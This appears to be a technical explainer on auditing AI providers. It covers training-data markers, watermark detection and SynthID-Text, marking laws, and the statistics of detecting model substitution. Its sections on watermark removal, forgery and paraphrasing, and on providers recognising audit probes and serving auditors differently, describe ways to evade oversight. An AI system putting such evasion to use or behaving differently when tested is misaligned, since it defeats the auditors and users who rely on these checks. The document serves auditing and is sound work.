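A marker is an invented piece of data, such as a new email address, that the investigator gives to only one provider. If an advertisement arrives at that address, somebody has probably passed it on or lost control of it. A unique web link works similarly, because the investigator can see when somebody opens it. But security software opens links automatically, so a single visit doesn't prove that a person read the conversation. If nothing happens, the investigator learns almost nothing, since a company could store the marker for years without using it.

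Markers can also test whether a provider trains its models on conversations. An investigator might mention in a conversation that the access code for an invented archive is 48213907. If a model released a year later completes the sentence with the same eight digits, the match is unlikely to be chance, because a random guess would be right once in 100 million tries. But models often fail to memorise a sentence they have seen only once, and developers filter their training data, so a model that doesn't reproduce the code may still have been trained on the conversation.

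A more sensitive test uses many markers and looks for small differences in probability. The investigator writes pairs of similar sentences, then tosses a coin for each pair to decide which sentence to send to the provider and which to keep private. When a new model comes out, the investigator checks which sentence in each pair the model assigns a higher probability. If the model wasn't trained on the markers, the sent sentence should have the higher probability in about half the pairs.

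Suppose training raises that share to 55%. The table shows how often the investigator would detect this increase, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

| Pairs | Wins needed | Chance of detecting training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 93% |

The coin toss makes this test convincing, because nothing except training on the sent sentences should make them more probable than the private ones. The main practical problem is getting the model's probabilities for sentences that the investigator supplies. Anyone can calculate these for an open-weight model, but endpoints that return logprobs usually give them only for the model's own output.

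Most people who suspect that a company trained a model on their data didn't plant markers beforehand. They can still check whether the model predicts their text unusually well, a method known as membership inference. But without randomly chosen markers, they have no fair comparison. A model may predict an email well because thousands of others resemble it, or because somebody quoted it on a public website. Comparing it with emails written after the model's training doesn't fully solve this, since the newer ones will also differ in their subjects and names.

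### Testing "we do not train on your data"

Suppose a chatbot's provider promises not to train on the conversations of customers who switch off training in their settings. Breaking that promise would take several steps, and an outsider can observe some of them much better than others.

| Step | What an outsider can do | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The provider defines the promise | Read the terms and check that the setting exists | Strong, but only about the wording |
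| The conversation leaves the device | Decrypt the traffic | Strong for the first recipient |
| The provider records the customer's choice | Look for a request that sends the new setting | Shows that the choice arrived, not that anyone obeys it |
| The provider keeps the conversation | Look for a shared cache, or for memory in a new session on a clean device | A positive result shows some storage; a negative result shows little |
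| The provider copies it into a training set | Nothing | None |
| A later model learns from it | Plant randomly chosen markers and test new models | A positive result is strong; a negative result is weak |

The wording of a promise not to train on "your data" matters because the promise may not cover every conversation. A provider might exclude conversations that a customer has rated, for example, or those that its safety systems have flagged. If the provider disclosed these exceptions, training on those conversations doesn't break the promise.

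Comparing a chatbot's network traffic with the training setting on and off is easy but often reveals little. The device has to send the customer's text to get a reply, so it sends the same text either way. The provider then sorts the text into training and non-training data on its own servers. An outsider can't observe that step, although a regulator may have the power to demand records of it.

Even a positive marker test might not show who broke the promise. If the chatbot's website sent the conversation to a session replay company, or the customer used a relay that logs prompts, the text could have reached the model's developer by another route. The investigator should plant the markers over a direct connection that sends the text only to the provider, and record the traffic. If the markers later turn up in that provider's model, the provider could still blame a leak, but it would have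 to explain how text sent only to its own servers got into its training data.

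## Checking outputs for watermarks

A provider that promises watermarks may be claiming that its outputs carry a hidden signal, that its detector finds the signal reliably, or that a particular essay or picture came from its model. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. A model could mark every answer while the detector misses half of them, and a detector that works well on unedited answers could be wrong about an edited paragraph.

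### Watermarks, credentials and labels

A watermark is part of the content itself. In text, it is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting. In an image, it is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels.

Suppose a provider watermarks a picture by making each pixel one brightness level lighter or darker, following a secret pattern of +1s and −1s. The detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies each difference by the pattern's value for that pixel, and averages the results. For an unmarked picture of a million pixels whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, this average is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The watermark raises it to about 1, or 20 standard deviations. In a crop of 10,000 pixels, the same watermark raises the average only two standard deviations above zero, even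 if the detector can still line up the pattern. Commercial image watermarks are more elaborate, but their detectors also get less data from a small crop.

A content credential is a signed note attached to a file. It follows C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity and also used by camera manufacturers. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is a public web page that reads these notes in the user's browser, but it does not check text. The signature is hard to fake without the signing key, but anyone can lose the note by taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format.

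A visible label is a notice that people can read, such as an "AI-generated" caption on a picture. Anyone can add a label or crop it out, so it is weak evidence of where the picture came from.

### The green-list test

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely studied text watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount to the logit of every green token. In the earlier example, three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If only the second token is green and the software adds 2 to its logit, its probability rises to 71%.

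The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to rebuild the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where g is the number of green tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and T is the number of tokens counted (not the temperature, as in earlier formulas). The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would produce, and the bottom is the standard deviation.

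With γ = 0.5, a 200-token text written without the key should contain about 100 green tokens. If it contains 130, then

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance. A 40-token text with the same 65% share of green tokens has a z of only 1.9, which about 4% of unmarked texts would reach.

The formula treats the tokens as independent. A text that repeats one phrase 20 times also repeats the same green tokens 20 times, which can produce a high score by luck. A detector can avoid this by counting each repeated sequence only once.

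Predictable text carries little signal, even when it is long. If the logits are 10, 1 and 0, the same bonus raises the second token's probability from 0.01% to 0.09%, and the model still chooses the first token more than 99.9% of the time.

### SynthID-Text

Google has used a different watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of it. The method holds a small tournament for each token. In the simplest version, with one round and two candidates, it works like this:

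1. The software draws two candidate tokens using the model's ordinary probabilities. Both draws may give the same token.
2. It uses the key and the last few tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1.
3. The candidate with the higher value wins, and a random choice settles ties.

The detector recalculates the values of the tokens in a text and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. In marked text, the winner has a value of 1 unless both candidates have 0, so two different candidates produce a 1 three-quarters of the time. If both draws give the same token, there is no contest and the chance is one half. The chance of drawing the same token twice, C, is the sum of the squared probabilities. This leads to a formula that Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, take from the original analysis of SynthID-Text:

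P(value of 1) = ½ + (1 − C)/4

For the three tokens with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, C is about 0.51 and the chance of a 1 is 62%. If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, the chance is only 50.5%. A text made up entirely of choices like the first would need about 300 tokens to reach an average z of 4.2, and one made up of choices like the second would need about 180,000. Real systems strengthen the signal by using several rounds, but there is still almost no signal when the model has only one sensible choice.

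In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) measured how passage length affects detection, using Google's published code on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose passages from each model. For 400-token passages, it found the watermark in 59% of Gemma's and 56% of Llama's. When the models wrote code instead of prose, the detector's AUC was 0.55 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama, barely better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

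These figures suggest that a negative result on a short passage is weak evidence that the passage is unmarked. If this detector checked 100 marked and 100 unmarked passages of 200 tokens each, it would return negatives for about 61 of the marked passages and 99 of the unmarked ones, so about 38% of the negatives would be marked text. Google's and Anthropic's own detectors may do better. Nemecek and colleagues scored texts by a simple average, whereas Google's published code also includes a trained detector. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what settings Anthropic uses.

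Many customers were more worried about quality. Anthropic says the watermark has no practical impact on quality. The tournament should not make any token more or less likely when averaged over all possible keys. In Nemecek and colleagues' trials, an AI judge that compared marked and unmarked prose showed almost no preference. On Gemma, marked code passed its tests 61.8% of the time and unmarked code 61.4%. On Llama, marked code did worse, at 60.7% against 63.8%. Customers can't run this comparison on Claude because they can't switch the watermark off.

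### Editing, forgery and misattribution

Replacing a word can spoil the evidence from several tokens, because the detector uses each token to work out the values of the ones that follow. If an editor who doesn't know the key replaces a share e of the tokens at random, and each value depends on the previous h tokens, Delbianco and colleagues calculate that the signal shrinks to

s = (1 − e)^(h+1)

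of its original strength. The amount of text needed to detect it grows by 1/s². SynthID-Text generally uses the previous four tokens, so replacing 10% of the words leaves 59% of the signal and requires nearly three times as much text.

The table applies this to a 200-token text in which every choice is like the three-token choice above. It assumes a single tournament round and a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

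| Tokens replaced | Signal left | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88% |
| 10% | 59% | 39% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

Real prose may start well below 88%, since many of its words are predictable. Delbianco and colleagues' own simulation suggests that, after ordinary editing, a text of around 200 tokens can be too short for a firm conclusion.

Heavier changes to the text damage a watermark more. Nemecek and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that paraphrasing with a second model greatly weakens such watermarks and that they do not survive translation. After Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, a program that supposedly removed Claude's watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, but nobody had published evidence that it worked, and its users had no good way to check without access to the detector.

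Forgery is the opposite problem, in which somebody produces text that the detector wrongly attributes to a provider. Gloaguen and colleagues cite research showing that people who study enough marked text can sometimes learn to forge or remove a watermark without the key. That research covered schemes that, like the green list, change the model's probabilities, so its success rates may not hold for SynthID-Text.

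A detector can also mislead without any forgery. If a person writes an article in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it, the English version carries the watermark because Claude chose every word of it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude just to clean up a human draft could also get a marked document. Anthropic says light proofreading may leave too little signal to detect, so this is less likely if Claude changes only a few words. According to Nemecek and colleagues, few error rates have been published for text that a person wrote and a model edited, although this is probably one of the most common ways people use these models.

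### Who can run the check

The holder of the watermark key can run the full test and see the score, but everyone else depends on whatever access the holder offers. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes Anthropic's text detector, which is in private preview for eligible organisations, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools. Some companies that need to check their own Claude outputs also have access. Researchers have described schemes that let anyone check for a watermark with a public key but not forge it, and a provider could use one of these instead.

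The meaning of a negative result depends on who ran the check and on what.

| Who checks | What they check | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|
| Key holder or approved user | A text found somewhere | The text may be human, or from another company's model, or too short, predictable or heavily edited |
| Key holder or approved user | Long, unedited answers fresh from the service | If repeated, either the service isn't marking its answers or the detector doesn't work |
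| User of a public credential checker | A file | The file may never have had a credential, or may have lost it |
| Outsider with no key or detector | The service's behaviour over many requests | The service has no watermark of the types tested, or the test missed it |

Testing answers freshly requested from the service is much more informative than testing text found elsewhere, because the auditor knows where the answers came from. Even if a detector catches only 56% of 400-token answers, it should miss ten in a row only about 0.03% of the time. The auditor should also submit texts that can't contain the watermark, such as old newspaper articles, because a detector that flagged everything would catch every marked text. If about 300 such texts produce no false alarms, the auditor can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate for that kind of text is below 1%.

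A detector could also help check relays. By early December 2026, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models that watermark their text. If long prose answers from a relay selling one of these models repeatedly lacked the watermark, the relay would probably be using another company's model. For six of the older models, however, the watermark may also be missing because the customer changed the temperature or similar settings. Finding the watermark would not show that the relay was honest, because Anthropic says its key can show only that Claude was probably involved. A relay could sell Claude Opus, answer with the smaller Claude Haiku, and still pass.

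Many detectors report only whether a text is watermarked, though the evidence is often unclear. Google's published detector can also return "uncertain". Delbianco and colleagues propose a way to decide when a result is uncertain, by comparing a text's score with the scores of similar texts known to be marked or unmarked. For example, if the text scores higher than all of 99 unmarked texts, the p-value for the hypothesis that it is unmarked is 0.01. Their method reports support for a watermark only if the score is unusual for unmarked text and ordinary for marked text. If the score is ordinary for both or unusual for both, the result is inconclusive.

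Customers can check some of Anthropic's other claims about the watermark without a detector. They can inspect the text for hidden characters and read the token counts in the usage record. Nemecek and colleagues report that these claims hold up. No outside test can check Anthropic's claim that the watermark can't identify a user. If a provider secretly gave each customer a different key, it could trace a text by seeing which key matched, and the outputs would look the same to everyone else.

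### Testing for a watermark without the key

Gloaguen and colleagues designed three tests that an outsider can run just by sending prompts and reading the answers. Each test checks for a side effect of one family of watermarks.

For green-list watermarks, the auditor asks the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The sentence starts with a phrase such as "I bought", followed by a digit repeated several times. A model without a watermark may choose one fruit more often than the others, but changing the digit should make little difference. With a watermark, the digit determines which fruits are on the green list, so changing it can sharply shift how often the model chooses each fruit. The opening phrase is too far back to affect the list. The auditor collects 100 answers for each combination of ten phrases and nine digits, 9,000 in all, then checks whether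 the same digits shift the choices regardless of the phrase. The auditor also shuffles the results to see how often chance would produce such a pattern.

The second test is for watermarks that replace the model's random numbers with a fixed secret list. The software starts each answer at a random place in the list, and the same prompt with the same starting place always gives the same answer. If the list has K starting places, the expected number of different answers after n requests is

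R(n) = K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ)

The auditor sends the prompt "This is the story of" 1,000 times and collects a 50-token answer each time. Without a watermark, nearly all the answers should be different. With a watermark where K = 256, only about 251 would be different, and with K = 2,048, about 791.

Other schemes turn the watermark off when the preceding words have appeared recently, to avoid repeating the same pattern. For these, the auditor asks the model 75 times to choose between two fruits under conditions that should turn the watermark off, and another 75 times under conditions that should leave it on. A clear difference between the two sets of choices suggests a watermark.

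In laboratory trials on open-weight models, the median p-value was below 0.05 only when a model had the type of watermark the test was designed to detect. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated that the green-list test costs under $3 on average and each of the others under 30 cents. They also tried variants of these schemes, including SynthID-Text, and concluded that their approach extends to those variants.

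"Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks" reports 2024 tests of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro that found no significant evidence of a watermark. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135. The services could still have used a watermark that works on a different principle from those the tests detect. The results also don't apply to services that have introduced watermarks since.

A positive result from these tests would show that a service probably uses some watermark. It would not identify the key's owner, measure the detector's accuracy or reveal who wrote any particular text. An auditor with an unmarked copy of an open-weight model could also use Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing, which can detect a watermark as a shift in the answers. A host that adds a watermark to comply with the law could therefore fail a test meant to catch model substitution.

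### Marking duties in December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their outputs in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as AI-generated. The duty began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reported the end of that grace period, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

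The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the type of content. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. The Commission's guidelines also exclude source code, very short strings of characters and outputs that only other machines will process, so a missing watermark in a generated program is not a breach. Nemecek and colleagues describe code as subject to the same duty as other content, which contradicts the guidelines.

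Organisations that use AI systems professionally have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has had human review or editorial control. A hidden watermark from the provider does not satisfy this duty.

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Delbianco and colleagues summarise its main technical terms:

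- Most content needs both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, but a watermark alone is enough for free-form text.
- Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens.
- They may restrict access to text detectors that could mislead people, provided that verified experts with a legitimate need can still use them.
- Their watermark detectors must be interoperable by 2 February 2027.

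Under the code, a 150-token answer without a watermark is not a violation. If a detector finds no watermark in a 250-token answer, the provider may have violated the code, or the detector may have missed the watermark. Providers that haven't signed the code can comply by other means, but they must show that those means are adequate.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Under a 2025 amendment, its main duties also began on 2 August 2026. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in their outputs, let users add a visible one, and offer a free public tool for checking whether their system made a file. Users can test directly with this tool whether a provider is marking its images, but the EU's code does not guarantee them a similar test for text.

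China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on several kinds of generated content that might mislead the public, and hidden labels in file metadata that identify the provider. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. An outsider can check the metadata fairly easily in a file downloaded straight from the service, but a copy from social media may no longer have it.

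### Audits of compliance

*Missing the Mark* examined how 50 widely used image generators handled marking before the EU's marking duty began. Its later version, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), reports that 19 of the systems (38%) had adequate watermarking and four (8%) had adequate deepfake labelling. Because the duty did not yet apply, these figures are a baseline, not a rate of lawbreaking. They may undercount invisible watermarks, which an outsider without the detector can miss.

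Repeating the study now would show whether the law has changed what providers do. An auditor could generate images directly from each service, inspect their metadata, run any public detectors, and record separately whether each image had a credential, a watermark and a visible label. Testing a copy of each image after ordinary compression or resizing would show which marks survive normal use.

Text is harder to audit because the detectors are mostly closed. As of September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues found that no provider had published how it calibrated its text detector or reported error rates for the general population of texts. Anthropic's private preview is open to eligible independent researchers, who could measure how often the detector finds the watermark in fresh Claude answers and how often it wrongly finds one in human writing. To be useful, the results would need separate figures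 for each length, language and type of text, since a good average on long English essays could hide failures on short answers.

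## How much a passed or failed test proves

A false-alarm rate of 5% means that a test flags one honest endpoint in 20. The chance that a flagged endpoint is dishonest also depends on what share of all endpoints cheat, which statisticians call the base rate, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

### Flags and base rates

Suppose 5% of endpoints cheat, and an auditor checks 1,000 endpoints using a test with a power of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test flags 40 of the 50 cheats and about 48 of the 950 honest endpoints, so only 46% of the flags are right. The general formula is

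P(cheat | flag) = bw / (bw + (1 − b)α)

where b is the base rate, w is the power and α is the false-alarm rate. The table also shows what happens if the auditor flags only endpoints that fail two tests, assuming that the errors of the two tests are independent.

| Endpoints that cheat | Flags that are right, one test | Flags that are right, two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
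| 30% | 87% | 99% |

Nobody knows what share of real endpoints fail to match their providers' claims, and it probably varies a lot. The relay audits described earlier flagged between a quarter and almost half of the endpoints they tested. Some of those flags may be false, but a flag is probably better evidence against an anonymous relay selling at a tenth of the official price than against a developer's own service.

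An auditor who tests many endpoints should expect some false flags. If all 31 endpoints in Gao and colleagues' 2024 audit had been honest, testing at the 5% level would have flagged about 1.6 of them on average, with an 80% chance of at least one flag. The researchers flagged 11, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a million such audits. Some of the 11 therefore almost certainly differed from the reference, but the total isn't enough to identify which ones.

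To keep the chance of even one false flag below 5%, an auditor can limit each test's false-flag rate to 5% divided by the number of tests, or 0.16% for 31 endpoints. This makes each test less likely to catch a different model. In the 20-request coin-flip test, the auditor would have to flag at seven or fewer "heads" instead of ten or fewer, and the chance of catching a different model that answers "heads" 40% of the time would fall from 87% to 42%.

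### Small validations

These calculations need a false-alarm rate, and published rates often come from few trials. Fang and colleagues had no false alarms when they compared each of 16 models with itself. If the true rate were f, the chance of no false alarms in 16 trials would be (1 − f)¹⁶. This is 5% when f is about 17%, so at 95% confidence the result rules out only rates above about 17%.

Their 28 further clean trials in September 2026 lower that limit to about 7% across all 44 trials. Even 7% may be too low, because 15 of the 28 trials reused models from the first set. All 44 also compared a reference endpoint with itself, and an honest relay may behave differently.

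Suppose 5% of relays cheat and the test catches all of them. If the test also flags 17% of honest relays, 24% of the relays it flags would be cheating. If it flags only 1% of honest relays, that share would rise to 84%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, an auditor would need to run 299 trials on honest relays without a false alarm.

The false-alarm rate also depends on who measures it. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the random-string test IRIS, reported a rate of 1.7%. When Fang and colleagues ran IRIS on their 16 same-model comparisons, it raised four false alarms, a rate of 25%. The small sample doesn't explain the gap, because four out of 16 is compatible with rates from about 7% to 52%. Fang and colleagues were evaluating a competitor to their own test and had to adapt its software to their setup, which might explain some of the gap. With a power of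 0.85 and a base rate of 5%, a flag from IRIS would be right 72% of the time if the false-alarm rate were 1.7%, but only 15% of the time if it were 25%.

### Real differences with innocent causes

A test can correctly flag an endpoint as different from the reference even when the provider isn't cheating. Suppose five of 100 endpoints substitute another model, ten run the claimed model with unusual but honest settings that the test always detects, and 85 match the reference. With the same power and false-alarm rate as before, the test flags on average 4 of the substitutes, all 10 endpoints with unusual settings and about 4 of the rest. Around 77% of the flagged endpoints really differ from the reference, but only 22% substitute another model.

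Repeating the test hardly helps. A second test clears nearly all the endpoints that failed by chance, but the ten with unusual settings fail again. The share of flags caused by substitution rises only from 22% to 24%, whereas it rose from 46% to 93% when chance was the only source of error.

To tell apart the possible causes of a failed test, an auditor needs evidence that differs from one cause to another. For example, a hidden system prompt raises the input token count, and a public change log may record a switch to a new model. Intent is harder to establish, because a deliberate choice can produce the same answers as an accident like Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025.

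### What a pass leaves open

How much a pass proves depends on the test's power. If 5% of endpoints cheat and the test has a power of 0.8, a pass lowers the probability that an endpoint is cheating from 5% to about 1%. The 20-request coin-flip test had a power of only 14% against a provider that substituted one request in five. If all cheating took this form, a pass would lower the probability only from 5% to 4.5%.

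Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give two reasons why an ordinary test can't show that two distributions are the same. With enough observations, the test will find a difference, because no two real distributions match exactly. With few observations, it may lack the power to detect a difference, so an auditor who wanted a provider to pass could send fewer requests.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis becomes that the endpoint differs from the reference by at least some margin θ:

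H₀: D(Q, P) ≥ θ  against  H₁: D(Q, P) < θ

The null hypothesis is that D, the distance between the endpoint's answers, Q, and the reference's, P, is large. Rejecting it is evidence that the two are close, and an auditor with too little data can't reject it. Pharmacologists use this approach to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one.

In the coin-flip example, suppose the auditor allows a margin of five percentage points around the reference's 70%. The auditor must then show that the endpoint's share of "heads" is above 65% and below 75%, each at the 5% level. With 200 requests, no result can show both, because any observed share high enough to rule out 65% is too high to rule out 75%. With 1,000 requests, an observed share between about 67.5% and 72.7% is enough.

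An endpoint whose true share is 70% would pass the 1,000-request test about 93% of the time, and the one that substitutes a fifth of its requests would pass about 1% of the time. But the honest provider whose chips produce 66% "heads" would pass only 16% of the time, even though it is within the margin. Reversing the burden of proof therefore makes it harder for some honest providers to pass.

Liu and Gandy extend the method to the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance used in Gao and colleagues' test, though they take its square root. In one trial, which resembles partial substitution, they mixed images of handwritten 3s into a set of 1s and tested whether the mixture was still equivalent to the 1s. The test produced false findings of equivalence too often when it relied on a normal approximation. Estimating the threshold by resampling the data kept that error under control, but in other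 trials this version more often failed to detect equivalent distributions.

The auditor still has to choose the margin. With the square-root distance, replacing a share ε of the answers moves the endpoint ε times as far as replacing all of them. A margin of 0.1 would therefore allow 10% of the answers to come from a substitute at a distance of 1, but 50% from a more similar one at a distance of 0.2. The distance matters too, because an endpoint could pass with any margin if it differed from the reference only in ways that Gao and colleagues' kernel misses.

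Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the smallest margin that the test can establish with a given power. But that margin shrinks as the sample grows, so it reflects the auditor's budget rather than the difference a customer would tolerate. Regulations sometimes provide a margin for clinical trials, but for a model endpoint somebody has to decide how much difference is acceptable. A scientist repeating an experiment may want a much smaller margin than a company that uses the model to summarise emails.

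### How many requests partial substitution takes

For partial substitution, an auditor can work out how large a test must be before a pass means much. Suppose a provider substitutes a share ε of requests, and each substituted answer has a probability q of giving itself away. A request then exposes the provider with probability εq, and the chance that m independent requests all fail to do so is

(1 − εq)ᵐ ≈ e^(−εqm)

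Setting this equal to δ, the chance of a miss that the auditor will accept, gives

m ≈ ln(1/δ) / (εq)

If the provider substitutes 10% of requests, the auditor has a 20% chance of detecting each substituted answer, and the auditor wants 95% confidence, then m is 3.0 / 0.02, or 150 requests.

Zhang and colleagues derive this formula for IRIS and show that it requires that honest answers almost never look suspicious. An auditor who sends 150 requests and flags the endpoint after one suspicious answer can keep the false-alarm rate to 5% only if no more than about one honest answer in 3,000 looks suspicious. If 1% do, the test will flag 78% of honest endpoints. In that case, the auditor has to count suspicious answers and compare the total with the number expected from an honest endpoint, which takes many more requests. The table gives approximate numbers for 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate.

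| Honest answers that look suspicious | Substitute's answers that look suspicious | Requests needed, 10% substituted | Requests needed, 5% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 20% | 150 | 300 |
| 1% | 20% | 600 | 1,800 |
| 20% | 40% | 4,500 | 17,600 |

Halving the substituted share doubles the number of requests in the first row but quadruples it in the last. Zhang and colleagues found examples of both patterns. For pairs of commercial models that IRIS could tell apart well, it needed about 8 requests to distinguish an honest endpoint from one that substituted 40% of its answers, 16 requests at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. The version they used for simulated audits controls false alarms more strictly, and the number of requests it needs rises at the steeper rate.

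The formula also assumes that the provider chooses at random which requests to substitute. If the provider instead substitutes every request during 10% of the hours in a week, an auditor who sends all 150 requests within one hour has about a 10% chance of choosing an hour when substitution happens. Spreading the requests over the week solves this.

Cai and colleagues measured how well Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing detects a substituted model when only some of the answers come from it. They took answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models and replaced from 0% to 100% of them, in steps of 20%, with answers from 8-bit copies of the same models. For each mixture, they ran 100 simulated audits with a false-alarm rate of 5%. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the test flagged the mixture only about 5% of the time, about as often as it would flag an honest endpoint.

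This is close to the hardest case for the test, because mixing in 20% reduces an already weak signal to a twenty-fifth of its strength. A different model mixed in at the same rate should be easier to detect. But a provider that keeps the right model and rounds its weights for some customers could probably pass this test whenever it wanted to.

### Probes that a provider can recognise

All these calculations assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. If it doesn't, the following argument applies:

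1. A black-box test gives the auditor only the answers to the auditor's own requests.
2. The provider can always recognise those requests.
3. The provider can answer them with the claimed model and answer everyone else with a cheaper one.
4. The auditor then gets the same answers whatever the other customers get.
5. Therefore, no result of the test limits what the provider does for other customers.

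The conclusion follows from the premises, and sending more requests doesn't help. A relay with no access to the claimed model can't satisfy the third premise, but most relays could buy enough access to answer a few hundred probes. The second premise is the doubtful one. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could look for repeated prompts and well-known benchmark questions, which would let it detect some tests but not all.

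Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently when tested. Their software detected the conditions of the official emissions test and fully applied the pollution controls only then. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI service is harder to check this way because its provider receives every request and knows which account sent it, whereas a carmaker doesn't see each journey.

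In a more recent case, people recognised the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw a cleaner service than the one Meta was running.

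### Theory of audits under manipulation

A group of mostly French researchers, including Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan, has studied this problem mathematically. They mainly examine whether an auditor can detect discrimination in systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as approving loans. Their results apply only partly to language models.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the argument above. If the auditor's only source is an interface that the provider controls, the auditor can't detect any manipulation that makes the answers comply with the rule. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider that answers the auditor honestly and then changes its model, keeping only the answers the auditor has already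 seen. The paper proves that if the provider's models can fit any data, no way of choosing questions limits the change better than random sampling.

Their formula shows how little such an audit guarantees. The difference in approval rates between two groups can be anything from −1 to 1, a range of 2. If the auditor has checked a share s₁ of all possible inputs from one group and s₂ from the other, the part of the range still open to the provider is

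2 − (s₁ + s₂)

Auditing 10% of each group leaves 1.8 of the 2. A language model can receive so many different prompts that any audit covers almost none of them. The researchers wrote that they hoped to show that regulators need more than black-box access.

Private information can help an auditor detect manipulation. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who knows roughly what the correct decisions should be. If the provider knows what the auditor expects, it can always choose answers that look both fair and plausible. If the auditor keeps the data private, the provider has to guess, and the more unfairness it hides, the more likely its answers are to look wrong. But this defence does little against model substitution, because a provider that recognises a probe can run the claimed model and return its real answer.

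In a 2023 paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing the audit interface with a second source that the provider can't manipulate, such as what ordinary users see. The two sources needn't match perfectly if the auditor knows how often they disagree by accident. In one trial, the auditor inferred people's gender from their names with 94.2% accuracy. The method detected manipulation 70% of the time when 127 of 750 queries were cross-checks.

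For example, 127 cross-checks with an accidental error rate of 5.8% should produce about seven disagreements if the provider is honest and about 19 if it alters 10% of the answers it gives the auditor.

The researchers also prove that the accidental error rate must not come from the provider, which could overstate it to hide its manipulation. The same risk applies to the composite null, because a provider that could decide which settings count as legitimate could add enough of them to make its substitution pass.

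### Hiding the audit

Auditors can also try to make their requests hard to recognise. Perfect recognition defeats any number of requests, but partial recognition only makes the audit more expensive. If the provider recognises a share r of the probes and answers those honestly, the number of requests rises to

m ≈ ln(1/δ) / (εq(1 − r))

The test needs 1,500 requests instead of 150 if the provider recognises 90% of them, and 15,000 if it recognises 99%. But if the provider can catch 99% of the probes only by treating 30% of ordinary requests as possible probes, it has to answer those requests with the claimed model too, and it loses 30% of the savings. The more closely the probes resemble ordinary requests, the more ordinary requests the provider has to answer with the claimed model.

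Fang and colleagues try to keep the provider from recognising their test by using questions that look natural and that the auditor can replace. They rewrote their fill-in-the-blank facts as ordinary questions, removed the fixed instructions and sent the questions one at a time. The rewritten test still caught all ten substitutions they tried and raised no false alarms in five trials, although five trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 45%. This defence assumes that the provider judges each request separately. A provider that looks at all the requests from one account may become suspicious of 200 obscure questions, even if each one, such as a question about the boiling point of an obscure chemical, looks harmless. Fang and colleagues do not claim that their test is secure against a provider that recognises every probe.

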